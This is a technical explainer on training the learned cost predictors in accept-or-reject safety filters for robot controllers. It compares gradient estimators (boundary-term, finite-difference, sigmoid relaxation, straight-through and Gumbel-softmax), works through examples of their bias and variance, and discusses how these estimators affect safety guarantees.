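# Training cost predictors through hard accept-or-reject safety filters: gradient estimators and their effect on safety guarantees

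## What is a hard accept-or-reject filter, and why does back-propagation stop at it?

A safety filter takes each action that an automatic controller proposes and allows, alters or replaces it before it is carried out. Engineers put such filters on robots and vehicles whose controllers learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward), because a controller can learn to do its task well without learning to do it safely. In many filters, a second learned model predicts the cost of the proposed action, and the action runs only if the prediction does not exceed a threshold.

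The rule is easy to apply but hard to train. Back-propagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes how a small change in each parameter would change a loss, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. When the parameters affect the loss only through a yes-or-no decision, the computed change is zero. So if a filter blocks too many harmless actions, an engineer cannot correct the cost model just by measuring the robot's success at its task and running back-propagation. Some estimators supply a usable gradient anyway, but each has errors, and a cost model tuned with them may no longer give the protection the engineer installed the filter to provide.

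### The parts of the filter

At each step the system is in some state s. The policy π_θ, a function with adjustable parameters θ, proposes an action a. The cost predictor c_φ(s,a), with its own parameters φ, estimates the cost of taking a in s, often the probability of a later failure such as a collision. The threshold d separates accepted from rejected proposals, and the fallback action a_fallback runs after a rejection. With A for the decision and ã for the action that the machine executes, the acceptance rule reads:

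A = 1 if c_φ(s,a) ≤ d, otherwise A = 0

ã = A·a + (1 − A)·a_fallback

The acceptance boundary is the set of state-action pairs whose predicted cost equals d. A false acceptance is an accepted action whose true cost exceeds the limit.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a filter into the same parts: a safety monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention mechanism. They observe that most existing filters use this kind of binary logic. Their monitor returns a safety margin, where higher is better, so the inequality is reversed and the negative of the margin corresponds to c_φ.

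Some filters of this form have no φ to train. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) computes the cost by simulating sampled control sequences through known equations of motion, and accepts the proposal if at least one sequence keeps the system safe afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters that rely on a verified model of the system. These filters may reject a safe action but never pass an unsafe one. A learned predictor needs no such model and can work from camera images, but it sometimes passes unsafe actions as well as rejecting safe ones.

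### Replacement, resampling and projection

The formula above describes replacement, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known example. It learns a safety critic, a function that estimates the discounted probability of a future constraint violation. If the estimate for the proposed action is at most ε_risk, the action runs. Otherwise, a separate recovery policy, trained to lower that estimate, acts instead. Recent robot systems use the same design. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) shares one critic and one safe policy among two-armed robots of different builds, and switches to the safe policy when the critic's safety value drops below zero. *SEVI* (2026) adds a second threshold, on the critic's uncertainty, and calibrates both thresholds on held-out data.

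The fallback does not have to be a learned policy. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a sequence of fallbacks for when no candidate action is admissible: brake to a stop, reverse to the last state that had an admissible action, replan with more candidates, and finally ask a human to take over.

A resampling filter draws another action from the policy when it rejects one. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) executes an action if the critic's failure estimate is at most ε, and otherwise draws again. The threshold ε changes during training. It equals (1 − γ) times the gap between the permitted failure rate and the previous round's average failure rate, where γ is the discount factor, so recent failures make the filter stricter. In practice, the method draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate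 among those that pass, or the lowest of all if none passes. Read literally, this rule always selects the lowest estimate of the hundred, so ε no longer affects the choice. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) screens candidate plans in batches of five and allows a fixed number of further batches before using a fallback.

Resampling without limit until an action passes is equivalent to changing the policy. The accepted draws follow the original distribution π_θ, restricted to the accepted set and rescaled to sum to one. If the number of draws is limited, all of them may be rejected. When each draw passes with probability 0.05, a hundred draws all fail about 0.6% of the time, but five draws all fail about 77% of the time. Resampling also cannot help when every available action is bad. *SafeLoop* (2026) compared resampling with rolling the robot back to an earlier stable state in manipulation tests.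 One hazard rate was 16.6% with resampling and 5.2% with rollback, because a robot wedged against an object may have no single action that frees it.

Projection replaces the proposed action a with the closest action that satisfies the constraint. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) approximates this to avoid the jitter of hard switching. It samples up to 200 candidates, discards those whose safety value does not exceed a threshold, and executes the remaining one nearest to a. The output of an exact projection can change continuously as the constraint boundary moves, which is why differentiable projection layers exist. The sampled version chooses from a finite list, so its output changes in jumps.

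Krasowski and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into replacement, projection and masking, and count a random draw from the verified safe set as replacement. For gradients, it matters more whether the action executed after a rejection still comes from the policy, as in resampling, or from outside it, as in replacement.

### How a cost predictor learns

The simplest way to train a cost predictor is supervised learning. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) trains its risk model on labels that record whether a violation occurred soon after the action.

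Short-horizon labels miss some dangers. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb: it has hit nothing yet, and no braking can save it. For this reason Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train their critic by temporal-difference learning, a form of regression in which the target contains the predictor's own estimate for the next step. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same scheme. In the notation above, with v = 1 if the current state violates a constraint and v = 0 if not, the target and the loss are:

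y = v + (1 − v)·γ·c_φ(s′,a′)

loss = ½·(c_φ(s,a) − y)²

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that follows, and γ is now the discount factor for failures. A violation sets the target to 1. Otherwise, the target is γ times the estimate for the next state and action, so with γ = 0.9 and an estimate of 0.2, it is 0.18. Over many updates, the estimated risk of a crash spreads backwards to the states and actions that led to it. In practice, a delayed copy of the network computes the target y, which the gradient step treats as a constant.

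The critic's estimates depend on which policy chooses the next action, a′. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that data from reckless early policies make even a cautious action look dangerous, because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy, as do Thananjeyan and colleagues, so the quantity it estimates already depends on the filter that uses it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so that the critic errs towards overestimating the risk of failure.

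The task reward appears in none of these losses.

### Why an engineer might want to use task outcomes

Regression penalises an error by its size. The filter's decision depends only on which side of d the prediction falls. Suppose d = 0.10. An action with true cost 0.60 and predicted cost 0.90 contributes a squared error of 0.09, and the filter rejects it either way. An action with true cost 0.09 and predicted cost 0.11 contributes 0.0004, less than a two-hundredth as much, and the filter wrongly rejects it. Swap the last two numbers and the result is a false acceptance. A training procedure with limited data and a limited network will tend to spend its effort on the first kind of error. (The error at 0.90 is not quite harmless under temporal-difference learning, since that prediction enters the targets of earlier states.)

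Some methods address this without changing the loss. During pre-training, Srinivasan and colleagues pick actions whose predicted failure probability is just below the threshold, reasoning that the critic learns the most from these about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Sue and colleagues manually tighten the threshold when the learned safety value is inaccurate. With a perfectly learned value, the threshold would be zero. Tightening it shifts the whole boundary, so the filter rejects safe actions along with unsafe ones.

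A filter can considerably reduce task success. In simulated manipulation tasks with an added obstacle, Tabbara and colleagues found that CrossSafe cut the share of episodes with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots it had seen in training, but task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7%. A simpler variant of their filter had a similar collision rate, 38.3%, and kept success at 31.3%. Strictness alone would not explain the gap in success, but a better-placed boundary between accepted and rejected actions might. The evidence is weak because the variants differ in both their critics and their fallback policies, and the simpler one's collision rate had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across training runs.

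Numbers like these motivate end-to-end fine-tuning, which updates φ with the gradient of a loss measured after the filter, such as negative task return. This would concentrate learning on the predictions that affect whether the filter accepts or rejects. However, task return contains no cost labels and may reward a false acceptance as much as a correct one.

### The derivative of the decision

Take a loss L that depends on the executed action, and hold the proposal and the fallback fixed. The chain rule gives:

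∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂ã) · (a − a_fallback) · (∂A/∂φ)

The first factor measures how the loss changes with the executed action, and the second is the difference between the two candidate actions. Both can be large, but the third, ∂A/∂φ, blocks the gradient. A is a step function of d − c_φ(s,a), flat on either side of zero, so ∂A/∂φ = 0 whenever the predicted cost differs from d, however steeply c_φ depends on φ. When the predicted cost equals d, A jumps between 1 and 0, and the derivative does not exist if a small change in φ can move the prediction across the threshold.

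With d = 0.10, a parameter change that moves a prediction from 0.080 to 0.081 leaves the executed action, and hence the loss, unchanged. A change that moves it from 0.0999 to 0.1001 replaces the action with another, and the loss can jump by any amount. Back-propagation computes a gradient of zero in the first case, and its gradient does not reflect the jump in the second.

Longer episodes do not give back-propagation a useful gradient either. With the starting state and all random draws fixed, later states depend on φ only through the executed actions. A small enough change in φ therefore leaves the whole trajectory unchanged, unless some prediction along it is exactly at the threshold. The same is true of resampling, because the position of the first accepted draw is a whole number and can change only in jumps.

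The fallback may also depend on φ, which adds a term (1 − A)·∂a_fallback/∂φ. If the fallback is the candidate with the lowest predicted cost from a finite list, this term is also zero almost everywhere. If the fallback minimises predicted cost over a continuous range of actions, the term can be nonzero, but it only indicates how to improve the fallback, not when to reject.

All of this concerns single samples. The average return over many states and proposals can still change as φ moves the boundary, because some proposals switch between accepted and rejected.

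### Two training problems

Papers on filtered reinforcement learning often say that a filter blocks the gradient, and they usually mean the gradient for the policy. Cao and colleagues write the policy update as a product that includes the derivative of the executed action with respect to θ, and conclude that a non-differentiable intervention rule keeps the learning signal from the policy. With the binary rule the loss of signal is partial. For a policy whose proposed action is a differentiable function of θ, and a fallback that depends on neither set of parameters, the derivatives are:

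| Proposal | ∂ã/∂θ (policy) | ∂ã/∂φ (cost predictor) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, predicted cost below d | ∂a/∂θ | 0 |
| Rejected, predicted cost above d | 0 | 0 |
| On the acceptance boundary | generally undefined | generally undefined |

The policy learns from every accepted proposal and loses the signal only on rejected ones. The cost predictor gets nothing from either.

A method that successfully trains the policy's parameters θ behind a filter may still provide no gradient for φ. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. They record each outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy acted, so the task policy learns as if certain actions lead to recovery. This avoids differentiating the filter. But φ determines which actions lead to recovery, which makes it a parameter of the environment's dynamics, and an algorithm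 that updates θ in that environment leaves φ unchanged. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic to penalize predicted failure in the policy's update, but they update the critic in a separate step, on its own loss.

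## What is the true gradient of an objective that contains a threshold?

Back-propagation gives a zero gradient for the cost predictor because it differentiates one outcome at a time. End-to-end fine-tuning needs the gradient of the average outcome over all the states and proposals the machine will meet. That average is usually differentiable, with a nonzero gradient.

### A smooth average of outcomes that jump

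Suppose an action's true cost u is uniform on [0,1]. Accepting the action gains u² on the task, and rejecting it gains nothing. The predictor outputs u − φ, so it is exact at φ = 0 and understates every cost by φ when φ is positive. The filter accepts the action if the predicted cost is at most d = 0.5, which means u ≤ 0.5 + φ.

For a single action, the gain is a step function of φ. An action with u = 0.6 gains nothing while φ is below 0.1, and 0.36 from there on. Other actions have their steps at other values of φ, and averaging over u gives a smooth curve:

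J(φ) = ∫₀^(0.5+φ) u² du = (0.5 + φ)³ / 3

Its derivative is (0.5 + φ)², so the exact gradient at φ = 0 is 0.25. Plain back-propagation through the accept-or-reject rule gives 0, no matter how many actions the engineer samples.

Rásonyi and Tikosi (2021), in *Convergence of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz algorithm in the presence of discontinuities*, call this the "smoothing effect of randomness". They study trading strategies whose payoffs jump when a price crosses a limit. They require, among other conditions, that the random inputs have a bounded probability density, which means no single input value has a positive probability.

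### The boundary formula

For a general filter, let Δ(s,a) be the gain of accepting over the fallback: the task outcome if action a runs in state s, minus the outcome if the fallback runs instead. The average outcome is then:

J(φ) = E[outcome of the fallback] + E[A·Δ]

If the fallback does not depend on φ, only the decision A does. Now raise one parameter φᵢ by a small amount h. Each predicted cost changes by about h·∂c_φ/∂φᵢ, and the decision changes only where the predicted cost was closer to d than that. Let p(d) be the density of predicted costs at the threshold, meaning the share of proposals per unit of predicted cost near d. The share of proposals that switch is then about p(d)·h·|∂c_φ/∂φᵢ|. Where the predicted cost rises past d, the filter newly rejects the action and loses Δ. Where it falls past d, the filter gains Δ. Adding up these changes, dividing by h and letting h shrink gives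 the gradient:

∇J(φ) = −p(d) · E[Δ · ∇c_φ | c_φ = d]

The vertical bar means "given that", so only cases on the acceptance boundary contribute. Such a case contributes more if accepting it makes a large difference to the task and if φ strongly affects its predicted cost.

In the running example, p(d) = 1, ∂c_φ/∂φ = −1 and Δ = 0.5² = 0.25, so the formula gives 0.25, as before. (The gain here grows with the true cost, so following this gradient makes the filter accept costlier actions.)

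Over a longer episode, the gradient has one such term for each time step. Δ is then the difference in remaining return between accepting and rejecting at that step, with the same filter acting afterwards. The density and the average are taken over the states the filtered machine reaches at that step.

### Why the derivative cannot go inside the average

Back-propagation on a batch averages the derivatives of the individual outcomes, but training needs the derivative of the average outcome. These are equal when the outcomes are smooth. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that estimators that differentiate each outcome along its own path do not work for discontinuous costs.

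In the running example, we raise φ from 0 to h and divide each action's change in gain by h. With h = 0.01, one action in a hundred switches to accepted, and its quotient is about 25. With h = 0.001, one in a thousand switches, and its quotient is about 250. The average over all actions stays near 0.25 as h shrinks, but the quotient for any fixed action is exactly zero once h is small enough. Back-propagation takes this limit for each action before averaging, so the gradient it computes is zero.

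An engineer can notice a zero gradient, but a threshold can also produce a nonzero gradient that is wrong. *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a minimal example. Draw v uniformly from [0,1] and let the outcome be x if v ≤ x, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of a sampled outcome with respect to x is 1 when v < x and 0 when v > x, so the average derivative is x. But the average outcome is x², and its derivative is 2x. The sampled derivatives include the increase in outcome for draws already below x, but miss the new draws that fall below x as it rises, each of which adds an outcome of x.

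Sornwanee criticises Theorem 5 of *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025). An integer linear program is the problem of choosing whole numbers, here 0 or 1, that minimise a linear cost under linear constraints. Geng and colleagues train a neural network to output the probability that each variable equals 1, and they penalise the expected violation of the constraints. To compute the gradient, they use a hybrid penalty in which a hard test on sampled 0-or-1 values determines whether a constraint is violated and a smooth substitute measures by how much. Theorem 5 gives the gradient as an integral of the smooth part's derivative over the draws that fail the test. The set of failing draws changes with the network's output, but the theorem has no term for that change.

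Geng and colleagues rely on the penalty being differentiable almost everywhere. Sornwanee replies that the original, fully hard penalty is also differentiable almost everywhere, yet its sampled derivative is zero.

The error can reverse the sign of the gradient. Take a single variable x with the constraint x ≤ 0.95, which only x = 0 satisfies, and suppose the network gives x = 1 a probability of 0.5. The sampled derivatives average 1/3. The missing boundary term is −0.45, so the hybrid penalty's true derivative is about −0.12. (Sornwanee's text gives −0.5 for the missing term, but differentiating the integral gives −0.45. The conclusion is the same.)

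The mistake happens to help in this case, because exact gradient descent on the hybrid penalty would settle at a probability of about 0.67 for the forbidden value, whereas the erroneous update pushes that probability towards zero. Sornwanee suggests this may explain the method's good reported results. The benefit does not extend to more variables. With two, the update is in general not the gradient of any function, so the usual argument that each small step lowers a loss no longer applies. Sornwanee also names a later paper, on generating test patterns for circuits, that uses the same method and so contains the same error.

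A filter designer can make this mistake by adding a penalty on the predicted cost of accepted actions. In the running example, suppose the gain from accepting is u² minus the predicted cost. Back-propagation at φ = 0 then returns 0.5, which looks like a usable gradient. But it omits the boundary term, which is −0.25, so the true gradient is 0.25.

A related error can affect resampling filters. The survey considers a draw from the uniform distribution on [0,θ]. Its average is θ/2, so the derivative is +1/2, but an estimator that differentiates the probability density instead of the outcome gives −1/2. The density 1/θ falls as θ rises, and the estimator omits the new draws at the upper end. If the filter in the running example resamples until an action passes, the executed costs are uniform on [0, 0.5 + φ], which is the same case with θ = 0.5 + φ. Raising φ therefore increases the average executed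 cost, but the estimator gives a negative derivative.

Adding noise to the inputs and averaging more sampled gradients does not help either. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (Suh, Pang and Tedrake, 2021) studies robots that touch and push objects, where forces change abruptly at contact. It proves that if a function has a jump, the average of its gradients at randomly shifted inputs does not converge to the gradient of the smoothed function. The gap is the height of the jump times the noise density at the jump. For a pure step function, every sampled gradient is zero, although the smoothed function has a nonzero slope.

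### Estimators that compute the boundary term

Since the missing part is known, an estimator can compute it and add it back. This is useful to banks because traders need the derivatives of an option's price to hedge it, even when its payoff jumps. The payoff of a down-and-out call, for example, drops to zero if the share price falls below a barrier.

Lakshtanov (2026), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs*, gives a procedure for simulations driven by Gaussian noise. For each simulated path:

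1. Differentiate the payoff in the ordinary way, ignoring the jump.
2. Move the noise along a fixed direction until the path lies exactly on the barrier.
3. Evaluate the payoff just on either side, which gives the height of the jump.
4. Multiply the jump by the Gaussian density at that point and by the rate at which the barrier point moves with the parameter, and add the result to the ordinary derivative.

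Lakshtanov's correction becomes the boundary formula above when d − c_φ is the quantity that changes sign at the barrier and the fallback does not depend on φ. A second theorem covers payoffs with many thresholds, where an early crossing can cancel later payments. In the running example, the same steps with a uniform density find the boundary at u = 0.5 and give exactly 0.25 from a single evaluation.

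The boundary term can make up most of the gradient. In one of Lakshtanov's tests, the share price was 80.1, the barrier was 80 and the option had 0.01 years left. The ordinary derivative with respect to the share price was 0.35. Adding the boundary correction gave 3.24, close to the finite-difference value of 3.26. In another test, the corrected method needed about 8,000 paths for 2% accuracy, while finite differences needed about 12 million. Each corrected path takes more computation, because it requires two more payoff evaluations for every nearby threshold, but this offsets only a small part of the saving. These are Lakshtanov's own benchmarks, on standard pricing models.

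*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) derives a similar decomposition in Bayesian statistics, for fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. It splits the space of random inputs into regions where the model is smooth. The gradient is then the ordinary one inside each region plus an integral over the boundaries between regions. An example in the paper shows that this integral matters even though the boundaries have zero volume. In the example, the sign of a hidden variable determines which of two distributions generated an observation, and θ is the centre of the fitted distribution. The region term alone is −θ, so training would stop at θ = 0. The full gradient there is about −4.2, and the true optimum is near −1.45.

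Lee and colleagues sample the boundary by requiring it to consist of flat pieces. They draw every noise coordinate but one, then solve for the last to place the point on the boundary. The resulting estimator is unbiased and covers simple probabilistic programs whose if-conditions are linear. The boundary of a neural cost predictor is rarely so simple. Lakshtanov's theorem allows curved boundaries, but it assumes a single direction along which the threshold quantity increases everywhere on the boundary. A neural predictor's boundary can bend back on itself, so that one line crosses it several times. An estimator that finds only one of those crossings is biased.

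For a safety filter, some of these quantities are easy to obtain. The predictor is a known network, so ∇c_φ can be computed by back-propagation, and many policies add Gaussian noise of known density to their actions. Δ is harder to obtain because measuring it requires running both the proposed action and the fallback from the same state. This is possible in a simulator that can restore a saved state, but generally not on a physical robot.

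A regression method from finance may suit recorded data better. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (Fries, 2018) lowers the variance by using separate regressions to estimate the density at the threshold, p(d) in the boundary formula, and the conditional average there, E[Δ·∇c_φ | c_φ = d]. Estimating p(d) requires only predicted costs, so an engineer can use many proposals that the robot never executes. The engineer can also estimate the conditional average without having both outcomes for the same case. Actions just below the threshold ran and those just above it did not, so one can fit the outcome times ∇c_φ on each side and subtract the two fits at d. This works if cases just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike. The fits also introduce some bias because they use cases near the boundary instead of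 on it.

### Finite differences

The simplest alternative needs no formula for the boundary. Run the filter with φ + h and with φ − h, subtract the average outcomes and divide by 2h. Because h is finite, some actions switch between accepted and rejected, and their jumps enter the estimate. In the running example, with the same sampled actions in both runs, the results are:

| h | Average estimate | Variance of one sample | Samples for a standard error of 1% |
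|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2533 | 0.27 | 44,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.25003 | 3.07 | 490,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2500003 | 31.2 | 5 million |

A smaller step h reduces the bias and raises the variance. A fraction 2h of the actions switch, and each contributes its gain divided by 2h, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/h. Lakshtanov gives the same rate for discontinuous payoffs and notes that the variance does not grow for smooth payoffs.

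These figures depend on using the same actions in both runs. If the actions differ, as they would on a physical robot, the variance grows as 1/h² and is about 22.6 instead of 3.07 at h = 0.01.

Rásonyi and Tikosi bound the error of a whole optimisation under this trade-off. With the best schedule for shrinking h, their bound after n updates falls as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many updates. For smooth outcomes and independent samples, they cite a rate of n^(−1/3), which takes 8 times as many. Their method also perturbs one parameter at a time, so a predictor with a million parameters would need two million evaluations per update. This limits the method to adjusting relatively few parameters, such as a shift in the threshold or the weights of a last layer.

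### When there is no gradient to estimate

The boundary formula requires predicted costs to have a density around d, which they lack when a deterministic predictor is applied to a fixed, finite dataset. Suppose the running example has five recorded actions with true costs 0.10, 0.30, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.90. At φ = 0 the filter accepts the first three, and the average gain is 0.066. The average stays exactly the same until φ reaches 0.05, where the fourth action passes and the average jumps to 0.127. The objective is a step function, with zero slope on every step and no derivative at the jumps. Fries makes the same point about simulated option prices, noting that a finite sum of discontinuous functions is not differentiable.

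As the data grows, the steps become smaller and more frequent and the staircase approaches the smooth curve J(φ), but each step stays flat, with zero slope. A gradient estimated from recorded data therefore estimates the gradient for the population the data came from. The estimate depends on how costs are assumed to be spread between the recorded points, and the engineer makes that assumption by choosing a step h or a regression.

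Even for the full population, the gradient can fail to exist. If many proposals share exactly the same predicted cost, as with a decision tree or a network that clips its output, a small change in φ can move all of them across the threshold at once, making the average outcome jump. A policy with very little randomness comes close to this in any one state. If the predicted costs of its proposals there are spread over a width w around d, the density p(d) is roughly 1/w, and the gradient grows without limit as w shrinks. Lakshtanov found the same growth for options close to both their barrier and their expiry, and argues that it comes from the true price rather than the estimator. Averaging over many different states usually keeps the density finite.

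Randomising the decision also makes the objective differentiable on a finite dataset, provided the filter accepts with a probability that varies smoothly with c_φ. The sampled decision is still 0 or 1, though. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) proves that, for common discrete variables, no weighting of the outcome's derivative gives the right gradient for every differentiable outcome. Practical estimators, including those that replace the hard rule with a smooth function, therefore have some bias, have high variance or need extra computation.

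## What do straight-through and relaxed estimators compute, and how biased are they?

Estimating the boundary term requires the density of predicted costs at the threshold and the outcome on both sides of it. A simpler approach is to use ordinary back-propagation but replace the derivative of the accept-or-reject step, which is zero and blocks the gradient, with the derivative of a smooth function. A relaxation uses the smooth function throughout training, so it also changes which action runs. A straight-through estimator runs the action that the hard rule selects and uses the smooth function only to compute the gradient.

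Straight-through and relaxed estimators both need the slope R′(x), the rate at which the return R changes with the executed action x. A differentiable simulator or a learned model of the outcome can provide it. One run then gives a derivative for every parameter of the cost predictor, with no search for the boundary. The estimates are biased for two reasons. Smoothing the threshold lets actions away from it contribute to the estimate, and the slope at one action may differ from the return gained by accepting that action.

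### The sigmoid relaxation

In the forward pass, a sigmoid turns the distance between predicted cost and threshold into a soft decision between 0 and 1, and the filter blends the two actions accordingly:

Ã = σ((d − c_φ(s,a))/τ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

ã = Ã·a + (1 − Ã)·a_fallback

The backward pass is ordinary back-propagation, which gives this estimate of the gradient of the average return:

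ĝ = −R′(ã) · (a − a_fallback) · [Ã(1 − Ã)/τ] · ∇c_φ

The factor in square brackets is a bump centred on the threshold d, with height 1/(4τ) and area 1, so lowering the temperature τ makes it narrower and taller. Because τ has the same units as the predicted cost, a sensible value depends on d. With d = 0.10 and τ = 0.1, an action with a predicted cost of zero gets a soft decision of only 0.73, and one with a predicted cost of 0.30 gets 0.12. At τ = 0.01, these decisions are almost exactly 1 and 0.

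In the running example, with gain u² and threshold 0.5, the exact gradient at φ = 0 is 0.25. The relaxed gain is Ã·u², so each action contributes u² times the height of the bump at u:

| τ | Average estimate | Variance of one sample | Samples for a standard error of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.06 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.2503 | 0.98 | 157,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.250003 | 10.4 | 1.7 million |

The estimate is too high because it averages u² over actions on both sides of 0.5, and u² rises faster above 0.5 than it falls below it. The bias shrinks with τ², while the variance grows roughly as 1/τ once τ is small. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) explains why the variance of a related estimator grows at the same rate. The squared gradient of a single decision can reach the order of 1/τ², but only when the decision is within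 about τ of a tie, which happens with probability proportional to τ.

In this example, a finite difference with step h = πτ has nearly the same bias and variance as the sigmoid. For τ = 0.01, the step is 0.031 and the variance is 0.94, compared with 0.98 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid therefore saves no samples here, but it takes less computation because finite differences need two runs for every parameter.

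### Straight-through estimators

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They wanted units that save computation by switching off large parts of a neural network. This requires an output of exactly 0, because a relaxed unit that outputs 0.02 saves no computation. As a heuristic, they used the gradient with respect to the unit's binary output as the gradient with respect to its input. The idea goes back to the perceptron of the 1950s.

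For a filter, the forward pass is the hard rule. The identity version of the backward pass treats A as if it rose one for one with d − c_φ:

ĝ = −R′(ã) · (a − a_fallback) · ∇c_φ

The sigmoid version restores the bump around the threshold:

ĝ = −R′(ã) · (a − a_fallback) · [σ′((d − c_φ)/τ)/τ] · ∇c_φ

The straight-through estimator differs from the relaxation only in that it evaluates the slope R′ at the action that ran, rather than at the blended action.

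In the running example, the gain is proportional to the decision, so the slope is the same everywhere and the sigmoid version gives the figures in the table. The identity version gives 0.333 because it averages u² over all actions, whereas the exact gradient depends only on actions at the threshold. More data does not reduce this bias, and the identity version has no temperature that could be lowered to reduce it.

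This bias can reverse the direction of training. Suppose accepting an action gains 0.3 − u², a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows with the true cost. At the threshold, accepting gains 0.05, so the exact gradient is +0.05 and the filter should become slightly more permissive. The best value is φ = 0.048. The identity estimator on average equals the mean of 0.3 − u² over all actions, which is −0.033, so it makes the filter stricter. This mean does not depend on φ, so training keeps making the filter stricter until it rejects everything. The sigmoid version at τ = 0.1 gives +0.021, which has the correct sign but is less than half the exact gradient. It settles near φ = 0.02 and loses about 0.3% of the attainable average gain.

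In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) studied when straight-through training converges, using a network with two trainable layers, hidden units that output 0 or 1, Gaussian random inputs and unlimited data. They compared three substitutes for the derivative of the 0-or-1 step function: the derivatives of the identity, of the ReLU function max(x,0), and of a ReLU clipped at 1. They proved that with either ReLU and a small enough learning rate, every update lowers the true loss and training converges to a saddle point or a local minimum. With the identity, this fails near certain local minima because the estimated gradient may not be zero there. In their experiments on the CIFAR-10 image set, networks trained with the identity or the plain ReLU moved away from good minima to worse ones, and the clipped ReLU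 worked best in the deeper networks.

These guarantees do not carry over to a filter. In the example with gain 0.3 − u², both ReLU substitutes have slope 1 for accepted actions and 0 for rejected ones, since no accepted action lies more than 1 below the threshold. Their average estimate is therefore the total gain of all accepted actions. This total stays positive well past the optimum, so training stops only at φ = 0.45, where the average gain has fallen back to zero. For a filter, the substitute's slope needs to be concentrated in a narrow band on both sides of the threshold.

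### A slope in place of a difference

The exact gradient contains R(a) − R(a_fallback), the gain from accepting. The estimators above use R′(ã)·(a − a_fallback) instead. These terms are equal if the return is linear between the two actions, as in the running example, but in general they differ.

If the return is R(x) = 3x² − 2x, with the fallback at x = 0 and the proposal at x = 1, then rejecting returns 0 and accepting returns 1, so the true difference is 1. The slope is 6x − 2. After a rejection it is −2, which wrongly suggests that accepting would reduce the return. After an acceptance it is 4, which has the right sign but is four times the true difference. The average of the two slopes equals the true difference. This holds for any quadratic return, because its slope changes at a constant rate between the two actions.

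Lowering the temperature affects this bias differently in the two methods. Suppose that the predicted costs of many similar proposals are evenly spread around d. With a narrow sigmoid, a straight-through estimator puts half its weight on actions just accepted and half on actions just rejected, so it averages the slopes of the return at the two ends. This average equals the true difference in return when the return is quadratic. For R(x) = x³, the slopes at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, so the estimator gives 1.5 at any temperature, while the true difference, R(1) − R(0), is 1.

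Across the narrow band around the threshold, a relaxation's soft decisions take every value between 0 and 1, so it averages the return's slope along the whole path from fallback to proposal. For any smooth return, that average is exactly R(a) − R(a_fallback). For a fixed predictor, a low temperature therefore removes both biases from the relaxation, but only the smoothing bias from the straight-through estimator.

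Neither method accounts for jumps in the return. Suppose the return is flat except for a drop of 100 when x exceeds 0.7, where a robot arm hits an obstacle. Accepting x = 1 instead of the fallback at 0 then lowers the return by 100, but both estimates are zero because the slope is zero on both sides of the drop. A simulator that models collisions as abrupt events therefore gives these estimators no information about the collisions.

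### Choosing among several candidates

Some filters choose from a list of candidate actions, for which a single sigmoid is not enough. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced a relaxation for such choices, which Maddison and colleagues discovered independently at about the same time. The filter gives each candidate a_i the score l_i = −c_φ(s,a_i)/κ, where κ sets how strongly the choice favours low predicted cost. It then adds independent Gumbel noise g_i = −ln(−ln u_i) to each score, with u_i uniform on [0,1], and takes the candidate with the highest sum. This selects candidate i with probability proportional to e^(l_i).

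The relaxation replaces the hard maximum with a set of weights:

y_i = exp((l_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((l_j + g_j)/τ)

In the fully relaxed form, the machine executes the weighted average Σ y_i·a_i. In the straight-through form, it executes the selected candidate. Both differentiate through the weights:

ĝ = R′(ã) · Σ_i a_i · ∇y_i

For example, suppose three candidates have predicted costs of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30, with κ = 0.05. Their selection probabilities are 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. If the noise draws are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3, the second candidate is selected. At τ = 1 the three weights are 0.42, 0.57 and 0.00, so the relaxed action is close to an even mixture of the first two. At τ = 0.1 the weights are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00.

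The accept-or-reject filter is the case with two candidates, where the fallback has a fixed predicted cost d. The filter accepts with probability σ((d − c_φ)/κ), where κ determines how random the decision is. τ only determines how smooth the relaxation is.

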